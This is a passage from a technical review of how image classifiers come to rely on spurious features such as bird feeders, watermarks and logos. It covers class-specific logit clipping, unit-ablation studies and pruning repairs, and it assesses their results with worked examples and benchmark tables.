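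Ranking by average contribution can also miss a feature that appears in only some images of a class. Suppose one unit adds 2.0 to the hummingbird logit in the 15% of training images that show a bird feeder, and another adds 0.5 in every image. The feeder unit averages 0.3 and ranks lower, although it accounts for all the variation between images. In the real network, Singla and Feizi's top five units for the hummingbird did not include a feeder unit.

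Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for variation. For one class, let uᵢ = wᵢ·aᵢ be the contribution of unit i to the logit, and let ū be the average of these contributions over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the contributions vary most around that average. Each direction is a weighted mixture of units, and its contribution to the logit is

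αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · ((u − ū) · vₗ)

The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class's logit. The components overlap less than the top units because their directions are at right angles. The worst class had 10 pairs of identical top images across its components, compared with 28 across units in the same network.

The group also set a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to trigger the class without the object. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase α, then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A component counted as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something other than the object, the top training images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell on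 it. One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the positive cases. They agreed on 322 components in 233 classes. The two studies used different networks, criteria and numbers of candidates per class, so finding fewer than the 630 pairs above does not mean that components reveal fewer problems.

To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the object associated with it. Several networks classified feeders as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on the feeders. They also classified graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas, and fountains as fireboats because of the water jet. An ordinary test set would not reveal most of these errors, since it contains few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

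### Clipping one class or cutting for all

With a spurious component identified, Neuhaus and colleagues correct the logit by a rule they call SpuFix:

new logit = old logit − sum of max(αₗ, 0) over the spurious components of that class

The rule removes a component's contribution only when it is positive, and only from the logit of the class for which the component is spurious. It requires no retraining or further labels.

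The difference from deleting a unit is easiest to see when the component is a single unit. For example, a mountain unit might have an activation of 1 when a picture contains a mountain and 0 otherwise, with weight 2 to the ibex class and 3 to the volcano class. If 40% of the ibex training pictures contain mountains, the unit adds 0.8 to their ibex logit on average.

| Treatment | Adds to ibex logit, mountain | Adds to ibex logit, no mountain | Adds to volcano logit, mountain |
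|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Deleting the unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping for ibex only | 0.8 | 0 | 3.0 |

Deletion removes all of the mountain's influence on the ibex class but lowers the volcano logit by 3.0. The clip doesn't change the volcano logit, and it reduces the advantage a mountain gives the ibex class from 2.0 to 0.8. Some advantage remains because α measures the distance from the class average, which includes some pictures with mountains. If 90% of the ibex pictures had mountains, the remaining advantage would be 1.8. The clip should therefore work best on features that appear in a minority of a class's images, such as the feeder. The clip never raises a logit, so it can help with an ibex photographed indoors only by lowering a competing class's logit.

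One could also set only the unit's weight to the ibex class to zero. That would remove the whole advantage without affecting volcanoes, but it is possible only in the last hidden layer, where each unit has a separate weight for every class. A cut in an earlier layer affects every class that uses the signal. Anders and colleagues, who searched ImageNet for artifacts by clustering heatmaps, remove an artifact's direction in an earlier layer. Neuhaus and colleagues describe that search as limited to a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes. Anders and colleagues note that such artifacts are hard to find because they nearly always appear alongside legitimate signs of the class, and so influence the network less than a trigger planted by an attacker.

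SpuFix can also be applied to other networks. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in the new network's last hidden layer that varies most closely with α over the training images of the class, and clip along that direction. They then measure how well the network's class probability separates feature-only photographs from test images of the class, using 100 classes with 75 such photographs each. The score is the AUC, which is the same as the AUROC described earlier.

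| Network | Training data | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

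The gain from clipping is large for the network in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the components and small for the others. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes, helped the other networks far more than clipping did. They attribute this partly to the dataset's labels, which include separate classes for flags, feeders and eucalyptus.

The adversarially trained network starts from a much lower score than the rest. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks by adding noise on and off the object, and they also found that adversarial training made ResNets depend less on the object. Adversarially trained networks, which are the easiest to inspect, may therefore be unusually prone to shortcuts. Singla and colleagues found that transformers such as ViT-B depended more on surroundings than convolutional networks did, but Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear trend by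 architecture. The newest networks in either study date from about 2023.

Neuhaus and colleagues had used α to select the photographs, which could favour a rule that clips α. They therefore gathered ten more photographs for each of three classes without using the network. With clipping, the number that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to the class fell from 6 to 3 for hummingbirds, from 8 to 4 for gondolas and from 7 to 0 for flagpoles. The samples are small, but they are direct evidence that a class-specific clip can reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. They do not show that deleting whole units would do the same.

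A classifier can also have a good AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends only on which images get the higher probability. The ConvNeXt-L with prior training on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 on the quill class before any clipping, but still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. All the feature-only photographs for the puck class were classified as pucks. The puck is tiny or invisible in many ImageNet pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network learned to recognise only the players and the rink, and never the puck itself. Removing the spurious features would leave the network with no way to recognise such a class.

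## Ablation experiments: a few units can carry one class

Pruning might leave a network unable to recognise a class such as the puck, but only an ablation can confirm such a prediction. The first large ablation studies seemed to disagree about how much single units matter, largely because they measured different things.

### Overall accuracy and class accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond to one class are the ones a network needs most. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as

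selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. The result is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if only one class activates it. They then ablated units one at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss.

In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and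 colleagues concluded that interpreting a network through its highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes and left open whether the result extends to units that respond to features such as water.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and also measured accuracy on each class. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they ablated a unit that responds to beds in the last convolutional layer. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Ablating any single unit in the three layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. For more than half of the units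 in the last convolutional layer, though, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on each of the 365 classes, it would do as much overall damage as removing the bed unit, but without a noticeable effect on any class. Zhou and colleagues found that removing less selective units tended to do more damage overall, while removing more selective ones did more damage to the worst-hit class. For a repair meant to leave every class usable, damage to the worst-hit class is the more informative measure.

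Zhou and colleagues also removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. The figures may be somewhat too high, since they do not mention using separate images to choose the units, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from random removal.

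The class that a unit's removal would damage most can also be partly predicted without ablation. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to do this, using three copies of AlexNet trained from different starting weights. On two other copies, it was right for 38% to 39% of units, whether it used the unit's selectivity, its correlation with the network's predicted class probabilities or its overlap with labelled concepts. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but too inaccurate to replace ablation before permanently removing a unit.

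### Rotation, batch normalization and dropout

The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy is always fairly large, even if the ablated unit has no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared single units with random mixtures of units. To ablate a mixture, they applied the same kind of random rotation as Darbinyan and colleagues, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. If information about classes were spread over arbitrary directions, ablating a single unit would do no more damage than ablating a mixture. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, ablating single units reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than ablating mixtures did. The difference in overall accuracy was much smaller.

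Training also affects how strongly classes depend on single units. *Batch normalization* rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread during training. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with it lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed, and that their units were less selective but carried more information about several classes. Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet and found that the largest drops in class accuracy became smaller. The large single-unit effects for beds and waterfalls come from AlexNet without batch normalization, so they may overstate what one unit does in a typical later convolutional network.

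*Dropout* sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can compensate for this by copying information to just enough other units. In their MNIST experiments, removing units did little harm up to the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that fraction, performance fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks trained on true labels. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing single units became much smaller in that layer but larger in the layer before it. Dropout had apparently moved some of the dependence on single units to the earlier layer instead of eliminating it. Overall accuracy was 2 points lower than without dropout in that last layer.

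Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablating a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because it trained with the unit in place. To study that question, they penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of their input. Someone pruning a finished network only needs to know what removing a unit does to that network, and ablation is the appropriate test for that. Leavitt and Morcos also describe an experiment by Ukita in which ablating units selective for orientation did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Selectivity for a feature may therefore predict importance in cases where selectivity for a class does not.

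### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues made the most detailed test of how few units a class depends on. They used a VGG-16 scene classifier trained on the Places365 dataset, and ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, by how much removing each one harmed the network's performance on a class. Using this ranking, they set groups of units to zero, without retraining, and tested the network on validation images.

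They measured class performance by balanced two-way accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network accepts and the share of other scenes that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, compared with 0.27% when guessing among all 365 classes.

| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resort against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
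| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the fall in accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% means that removing 20 units, or 4% of the layer, cut the share of ski resorts it recognises from about 63% to about 7%. Other classes showed a similar effect. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 units for each class in turn, two-way accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points compared with the full network.

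The top 20 units are enough only for an easy version of the task. Most of the other 364 kinds of scene contain no snow, so a network can score well without being able to tell a ski resort from a snowy mountain.

Other classes also lost accuracy, although the overall change was small. A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to about 255 points of class accuracy, and the ski resort class can account for at most 100 of them. More than half of the net loss therefore came from other classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units matching a recognisable concept most closely tend to be important to many classes, so scenes with snow, mountains or trees are the most likely to have lost accuracy.

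These ablations don't prove that pruning a shortcut makes a class collapse, because Bau and colleagues chose units whose removal damaged accuracy on the class, whereas a repair chooses units that respond to a spurious feature. Two unrelated sets of 20 units in a layer of 512 would share fewer than one unit on average. But a shortcut's units are related to the class, because they raise its logit whenever the feature is present. Pruning them may reduce accuracy on tagged horses only because the classifier had been using the tag to identify them, so the test for collapse is accuracy on horse images without the tag.

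### When to expect a collapse

In the last hidden layer, one can state exactly when removing units turns a correct answer into a mistake. Let c be the correct class and z its logit before the cut. The network makes a mistake if, for at least one rival class r,

Σ over removed units i of (w_ci − w_ri)·aᵢ > z_c − z_r

The left side is how much more the removed units contributed to the correct class's logit than to the rival's. The right side is the correct class's lead over the rival before ablation. Accuracy on a class collapses when this inequality holds for most of its images. For units in earlier layers, the same comparison applies to the measured changes in the logits.

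In a hypothetical classifier, a snow unit has activation 1 when a picture contains snow and 0 otherwise. Snow defines the snowfield class but is only a common setting for chalets. The unit's weight is 3 to snowfields, 1 to chalets, and 0 to deserts and cottages. Buildings lower the snowfield logit enough that the classifier never predicts snowfield for a picture with a building.

| Image | Correct class against rival, before | After removing the snow unit |
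|---|---|---|
| Snowfield (rival: desert) | 3.5 to 1.5, correct | 0.5 to 1.5, wrong |
| Chalet in snow (rival: cottage) | 4.0 to 2.5, correct | 3.0 to 2.5, correct |
| Chalet in summer (rival: cottage) | 3.0 to 2.5, correct | 3.0 to 2.5, correct |
| Cottage in snow (rival: chalet) | 2.5 to 3.0, wrong | 2.5 to 2.0, correct |

After pruning, snow no longer leads the network to mistake cottages for chalets, and the network still recognises chalets by their other features. However, it now mistakes snowfields for deserts, an error that a test on only chalets and cottages would miss.

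The outcome changes if two snow units each supply half of the contribution in the example. Removing one of them leaves the snowfield ahead by 2.0 to 1.5, but leaves the cottage in snow at a tie, 2.5 to 2.5. Removing both gives the results in the table. When features are spread over several units, removing a few may preserve recognition of the class but leave the shortcut in place, and removing enough to fix the shortcut may also harm recognition of the class.

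Collapse is therefore likely when the pruned units carry a core feature of the class and the remaining units provide too little evidence to identify it. It is also likely when the feature is spurious but the network has learned nothing else about the class, as Neuhaus and colleagues concluded about the puck. In that case training has failed, and the network needs to be retrained on the class because choosing units more carefully would not fix the problem.

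Scene classes are harder to separate from their surroundings. If someone considered snow, mountains, houses and trees only the surroundings of a ski resort and pruned the four units that detect them, two-way accuracy on ski resorts would fall to 64.0%.

### Neuron Shapley and the repair of a face classifier

Ghorbani and Zou tested whether Shapley values, which account for units that can replace each other, find smaller sets of critical units. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with over 17,000 filters, removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

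The network needs these filters for the whole task, not just for one class. They are more common in early layers, where filters detect colours and textures that many classes use. This is a reason for caution when pruning early layers, even for the skin-lesion patches that Linhardt and colleagues could best isolate there, because a filter that responds to a patch's colour may also be needed for every diagnosis.

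To find filters specific to one class, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance as the share of that class's images that the network recognises. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells while leaving overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing 10 filters lowered accuracy to 20% and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. When they ranked filters by *neuron conductance*, a gradient-based score, removing 10 and 20 filters lowered accuracy only to 64% and 40%. The number of units that seem to carry a class therefore depends heavily on the ranking method.

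One of the critical filters for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. A unit that responds to a spurious feature can thus be among those a class depends on most. Ghorbani and Zou removed this filter only as part of a larger set, so its share of the damage is unknown.

Ghorbani and Zou's repair of a face classifier comes closer to pruning a shortcut, because they chose which units to remove based on an unwanted behaviour. The classifier, a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet, predicted gender from photographs of celebrities. It was 98.0% accurate on ordinary test images but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in a second dataset with four equally represented groups. They computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on the second dataset and removed the filters with the most negative values, which were lowering accuracy.

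Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the dataset rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average only to 88.7%. No class collapsed here, but part of the success comes from the ranking, which favours units whose removal raises accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou don't mention using separate images to choose the filters and to test the result, so the gain on new faces could be smaller. They also don't identify the features behind the errors. The repair needs a labelled dataset that already shows the classifier's weakness.

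In a further experiment, Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by how much they helped an attacker, penalising any contribution to ordinary accuracy. The attacker altered images imperceptibly to make Inception-v3 give a chosen wrong answer. Removing 16 filters lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 7 points. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, a similar reduction in attack success required removing 20 filters, and accuracy fell by almost 21 points. Ghorbani and Zou caution that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can still find new attacks. The comparison still shows how much accuracy can be preserved when the ranking takes ordinary performance into account.

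### Transformers and newer networks

Later studies on other kinds of network support the general finding, but they choose units differently from Bau and colleagues or remove different things. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied ViT-Base, an image transformer, on the 20 broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, such as fish and insects. They compared each neuron's mean absolute activation on a group with its activation on the whole dataset, then removed the neurons most specific to that group until accuracy on it had fallen by a set fraction.

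This took far more neurons than in VGG-16, on average 12.5% of all the neurons in the fully connected layers, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Part of the difference is probably because the neurons were chosen by activation, which predicts damage less well than a direct test, and because each target was a group of classes instead of a single one. Removing the neurons for one group also harmed related groups, as with fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles, though the harm could be greater in one direction than the other.

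When Pochinkov and colleagues aimed for an 80% drop in the target group's accuracy instead of 50%, they damaged performance on other groups much more. They suggest that the attention layers, which they left unchanged, still supplied strong evidence for the target group.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) selects sets of connected neurons that represent a concept. In image transformers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81 points. This shows that the choice of neurons affects accuracy, but not that removing the selected sets affects only one class.

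*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports per-class results for a general-purpose audio model. On a music dataset, removing 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz did more targeted damage than removing 26 random neurons. Removing the selected neurons also improved accuracy on country and pop. The paper suggests that the network had relied too much on these neurons and therefore misclassified some country and pop recordings. In a separate test on emotional speech, removing selected neurons reduced accuracy on anger and happiness but changed accuracy on other emotions only slightly.

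*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) selects attention heads for removal by their link to an unwanted association, as a repair would. The study removes heads linked to gender when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies people's occupations. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on doctors and 5.7 on soldiers, but fell by 5.4 on nurses. Average accuracy over the 19 occupations with significant gender bias did not fall. According to the paper, the same heads had steered female doctors towards the nurse label and inflated accuracy on nurses. The losses were far from a collapse, but the average alone would have hidden that some classes gained accuracy while others lost it. Heads are larger components than neurons, so the result does not show that pruning a few neurons would have the same effect.

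### How other units compensate

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for pairs of units that can replace each other in a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. For one pair, the network recognised more than half of the 6s after losing either unit but misclassified them after losing both.

Gains can combine in the same way. Removing another pair raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, more than the 3.14 and 0.45 points from removing each unit alone. Removing the pair also caused large losses on other digits. The network is so small that removing its most important unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points.

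Later units can also change their activity when an earlier unit is removed, even without retraining. If the removed unit had been suppressing a later one, the later unit becomes more active. When such changes partly restore the original output, researchers call the effect *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed an attention head and measured how the direct effect of each neuron in the final fully connected layer changed. For about 60% of the neurons, the change was negligible. In most of the models examined, the neurons that contributed most to the repair normally work against the correct answer, and they did so less after the head was removed.

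Self-repair can protect a class from collapse after pruning, but it can also preserve a shortcut after its most obvious unit has been removed. Tests limited to late layers may miss some self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that the measure used in earlier work becomes less reliable further from the output, and says this is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers.

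Compensation also occurs in vision models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removes whole blocks of layers, singly and in groups, from a network that combines two architectures. As a control, it replaces the ablation with a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. The experiment does not show how much compensation follows the removal of a single unit.

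Retraining gives the remaining units far more opportunity to compensate. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters in one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, then retrained the layers after the cut. One pass through the training set restored top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones) to within one percentage point of its original value. Even after repeated rounds of cutting and retraining, with about 80% of the layer's filters removed, accuracy recovered to within 4 points.

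In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), removing the 10% of neurons with the largest absolute weights from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 left accuracy on CIFAR-10 near chance even after 20 passes of retraining. The damage that retraining did not repair came mostly from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Networks recovered from cuts in other weight ranges and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy. Removing 80% of a layer at random, as Meyes and colleagues did, would also remove most of its high-weight filters, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless it matters where in the network the cut is made.

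The network's ability to recover also creates a risk for shortcut removal. If tags still appear with horses in the retraining images, the remaining units can learn to use the tag again as they restore accuracy on horses. Researchers therefore have to compare clean and marked images after retraining as well as after pruning.

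## Tests with planted text and watermarks

Comparing clean and marked images is easiest when researchers add the mark themselves. Photographs that already have a copyright tag may also share a photographer, a type of event or a camera angle, and any of these could affect a network's accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of soft pruning by pasting the mark onto copies of clean photographs, so that the two sets differ only in the mark. Researchers who study backdoor attacks paste in an attacker's trigger in the same way.

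Comparing the same image with and without a mark also shows how many answers the mark changes. In *S²COPE* (2026), a study of automatic concept discovery, researchers added a coloured patch to images of malignant skin lesions that a classifier had identified correctly. The classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. It still got 59.9% wrong after the researchers filtered images with patches out of the training data and refitted it.

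Planting marks in a dataset also lets researchers set how strongly the marks correlate with a label or with each other. *ICON decomposition* (2026), an audit of skin-lesion classifiers, inserted an artificial microscope artifact into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images. It then added timestamps to some of the images that had the artifact, raising the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, a unit that responds only to timestamps would also score highly for the microscope artifact, but pruning that unit would not reduce the network's reliance on the microscope artifact.

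### Measuring the repair

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for removing concepts from image networks, propose two measures that suit paired images. *Collateral damage* is the accuracy lost on images without the mark. *Steering disparity* is the share of the mark's damage that remains after the repair:

disparity = (clean accuracy before − marked accuracy after) / (clean accuracy before − marked accuracy before)

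If a network scores 90% on clean images and 60% on marked ones, and pruning raises the score on marked images to 84%, the disparity is (90 − 84)/(90 − 60), or 0.2. Zero means full recovery, 1 means no improvement, and anything above 1 means the repair made things worse. Because the formula uses clean accuracy from before the repair, pruning can't lower the disparity by reducing accuracy on clean images. The benchmark removes directions instead of units, but the formula works for both.

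Neither measure shows whether the choice of units mattered. To test that, researchers need to remove the same number of random units from the same layers, repeat this several times, and refit the final layer each time if they refit it after the original pruning. Without this control, they can't rule out that an improvement came from having fewer units, whichever ones were removed. Ideally, the random units should be about as active as the chosen ones, since removing units that are almost always inactive changes little.

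### Class names written on photographs

For the editing experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. Half of the training images had the correct class name written in the top left corner. Each of the 1,000 test images had a random class name there instead, usually a wrong one. The network scored 69.9% on images without misleading text and 58.8% on these test images.

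They then deleted the text units that MILAN had identified, starting with those that mattered least to validation accuracy. They do not describe refitting the final layer.

| Text units deleted | Accuracy with random names | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 61.9% | 0.72 |
| 13 | 63.7% | 0.56 |

Deleting 13 of the 300 text units worked best, recovering a little under half of the loss. The researchers needed the misleading images to find that number, and someone repairing a real classifier might not have such images. To choose a number without them, the researchers looked for the last point before validation accuracy fell for good, which gave 8 units. This rule probably stops too early because half of the validation images have the correct name on them.

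For comparison, the researchers ranked all 1,024 units by the same validation test, regardless of their descriptions, and deleted them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the 4.9-point gain did not come merely from deleting units that the network could spare, and the descriptions must have contributed to it. The researchers did not test random deletion here, although they used random orderings in a separate experiment on the importance of different kinds of unit. Deleting random units from among the 300 would show whether starting with the least important text units helped or hindered the repair.

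The unintended harm from deletion is also unknown, because the results after deletion cover images with random names and validation images, but not images without text. The results are not broken down by the ten classes either.

### A logo pasted onto trucks

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides a more complete removal curve. The researchers fitted a linear classifier on top of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on a logo in the lower left corner of some garbage truck pictures. When the researchers pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other trucks labelled as garbage trucks.

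A supervised ResNet-50 and two networks trained without labels or text each lost less than one point. CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, which Kauffmann and colleagues suggest makes writing in an image unusually useful to it. The same photographs can therefore produce a shortcut in one network but not in another.

They removed the channels most responsive to text from an early layer. The disparities in the last column follow from their accuracies.

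| Channels removed | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, with logo | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.84 |

Pruning one channel restores most of the lost accuracy, and pruning five to ten removes the effect of the logo without measurably reducing accuracy. Pruning 20 also removes the effect, but accuracy on all images falls nearly as low as it was on marked images before the repair. The gap between the two columns doesn't show this loss, because it is about the same for 20 channels as for ten. The differences between the middle rows are tiny, because each image counts for a quarter of a point.

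Kauffmann and colleagues say they built the truck classifiers on each version of the network, including the pruned ones, which suggests that they fitted a new final layer after each round of pruning. The classifier in the top row also had a final layer fitted to the same trucks, so refitting alone can't explain the improvement. Their table doesn't include results for removing random channels. Removing one random channel seems unlikely to do as well, but removing 20 at random would show how much of the loss at 20 channels comes from losing text detectors and how much from losing any 20 channels in that layer.

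The researchers argue for repairing the shared network because every classifier built on it benefits. But those classifiers would also inherit the damage from pruning, so one that needs to read shop signs would lack the removed text channels. The researchers tested the pruned network only on trucks, not on the 16 kinds of fish they also used.

### Chinese watermarks in ImageNet networks

The logo affected one class, but some watermarks in ImageNet affect more than one. Many pictures in its "carton" class have Chinese characters across the middle, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG-16 that uses them to recognise cartons. Some of the pictures also have timestamps and web addresses near the edge, but a network is unlikely to learn these because the usual preprocessing crops them out.

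Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested how far the problem extends. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and pasted a string of seven random characters at a random position on a copy of each. They made separate sets for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for digits. For each unit they computed the AUROC, here called A, for separating marked from unmarked images, and defined its sensitivity as

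d = max(A, 1 − A)

By this measure, a unit that the watermark reliably switches off is as sensitive as one that it switches on. The same measure was applied to the class logits.

Nearly all of the 20 networks tested, including AlexNet, several ResNets and DenseNets, and two transformers, had class logits sensitive to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were affected. Besides cartons, these included monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, which have no particular connection with writing. The classes most sensitive to the other three kinds of text were ones such as web sites and book jackets, where writing is a legitimate clue. Bykov and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that only the response to Chinese characters is a shortcut. Some logits reliably fell when a Chinese watermark appeared.

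To test a repair, researchers kept a DenseNet-161 fixed, ranked the 2,204 units in its last hidden layer by sensitivity to Chinese characters, and removed the most sensitive ones. They then trained a new linear layer on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs in 256 classes. They did this with nine different fractions of the units removed, from 0.5% to 50%, and once with none removed.

Dropping 0.5% of the units (about 11) greatly reduced the highest sensitivity among the new class logits. Dropping 10% (about 220) reduced it further without a significant loss of accuracy. The full curves appear only as a graph. As in Darbinyan and colleagues' experiment, choosing units by what they encode makes sense here because the final layer is new.

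Bykov and colleagues report no control in which they removed random units. Removing 11 random units would probably not lower sensitivity to watermarks, so the control matters less for that part of their result. But a layer of 2,204 units may well be able to lose 220 random ones without much effect on accuracy, in which case the stable accuracy is weak evidence of how cleanly the watermark units separate from the rest. They also ranked the units using only Chinese characters, so the removed units may include general text detectors that help to recognise book jackets.

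They also measured only the sensitivity of the new logits, not the errors that watermarks cause on Caltech-256. The two can differ, partly because AUROC doesn't compare each image with its own watermarked copy. Suppose a watermark raises a class's logit by 0.5 on every image, and the logit varies between images with a standard deviation of 2. If the logits are normally distributed, a random marked image has a higher logit than a random unmarked one only 57% of the time, so d is just 0.57. But the watermark is still enough to change the answer on any image where the leading class is ahead of this one by less than 0.5.

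### From planted marks to diffuse features

Zaigrajew and colleagues found the same disagreement between detecting a mark and undoing its effect. They tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar network) and DINOv2 on ImageNet-W, which overlays transparent text on ImageNet pictures, and ImageNet-C, which degrades whole pictures with blur, noise and the like. From 500 pairs of images they computed a direction v of length 1 for each mark or corruption and removed it from the final activations h:

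new h = h − (v · h)·v

Several ways of finding v are closely related to the unit scores above. The entries of the "difference in means" direction are the contrasts of the individual units, and AurA weights each unit by how far its AUROC exceeds 0.5. LAT takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction that these differences have most in common. The fourth method in the table below uses the direction that a linear support vector machine (SVM) finds to separate marked from clean images. The figures in the table are disparities for SigLIP.

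| Direction | "Husky" on cats | "Church" on goldfish | Shot noise | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| AurA | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

On the watermarks, removing the LAT direction came closest to full recovery, although that direction was poor at detecting them. The SVM direction was among the best detectors, but removing it left much more of the damage. The direction that best detects a mark may therefore be a poor choice for removal. These results do not measure how well pruning would have worked, because removing a direction changes many units slightly, while pruning silences a few.

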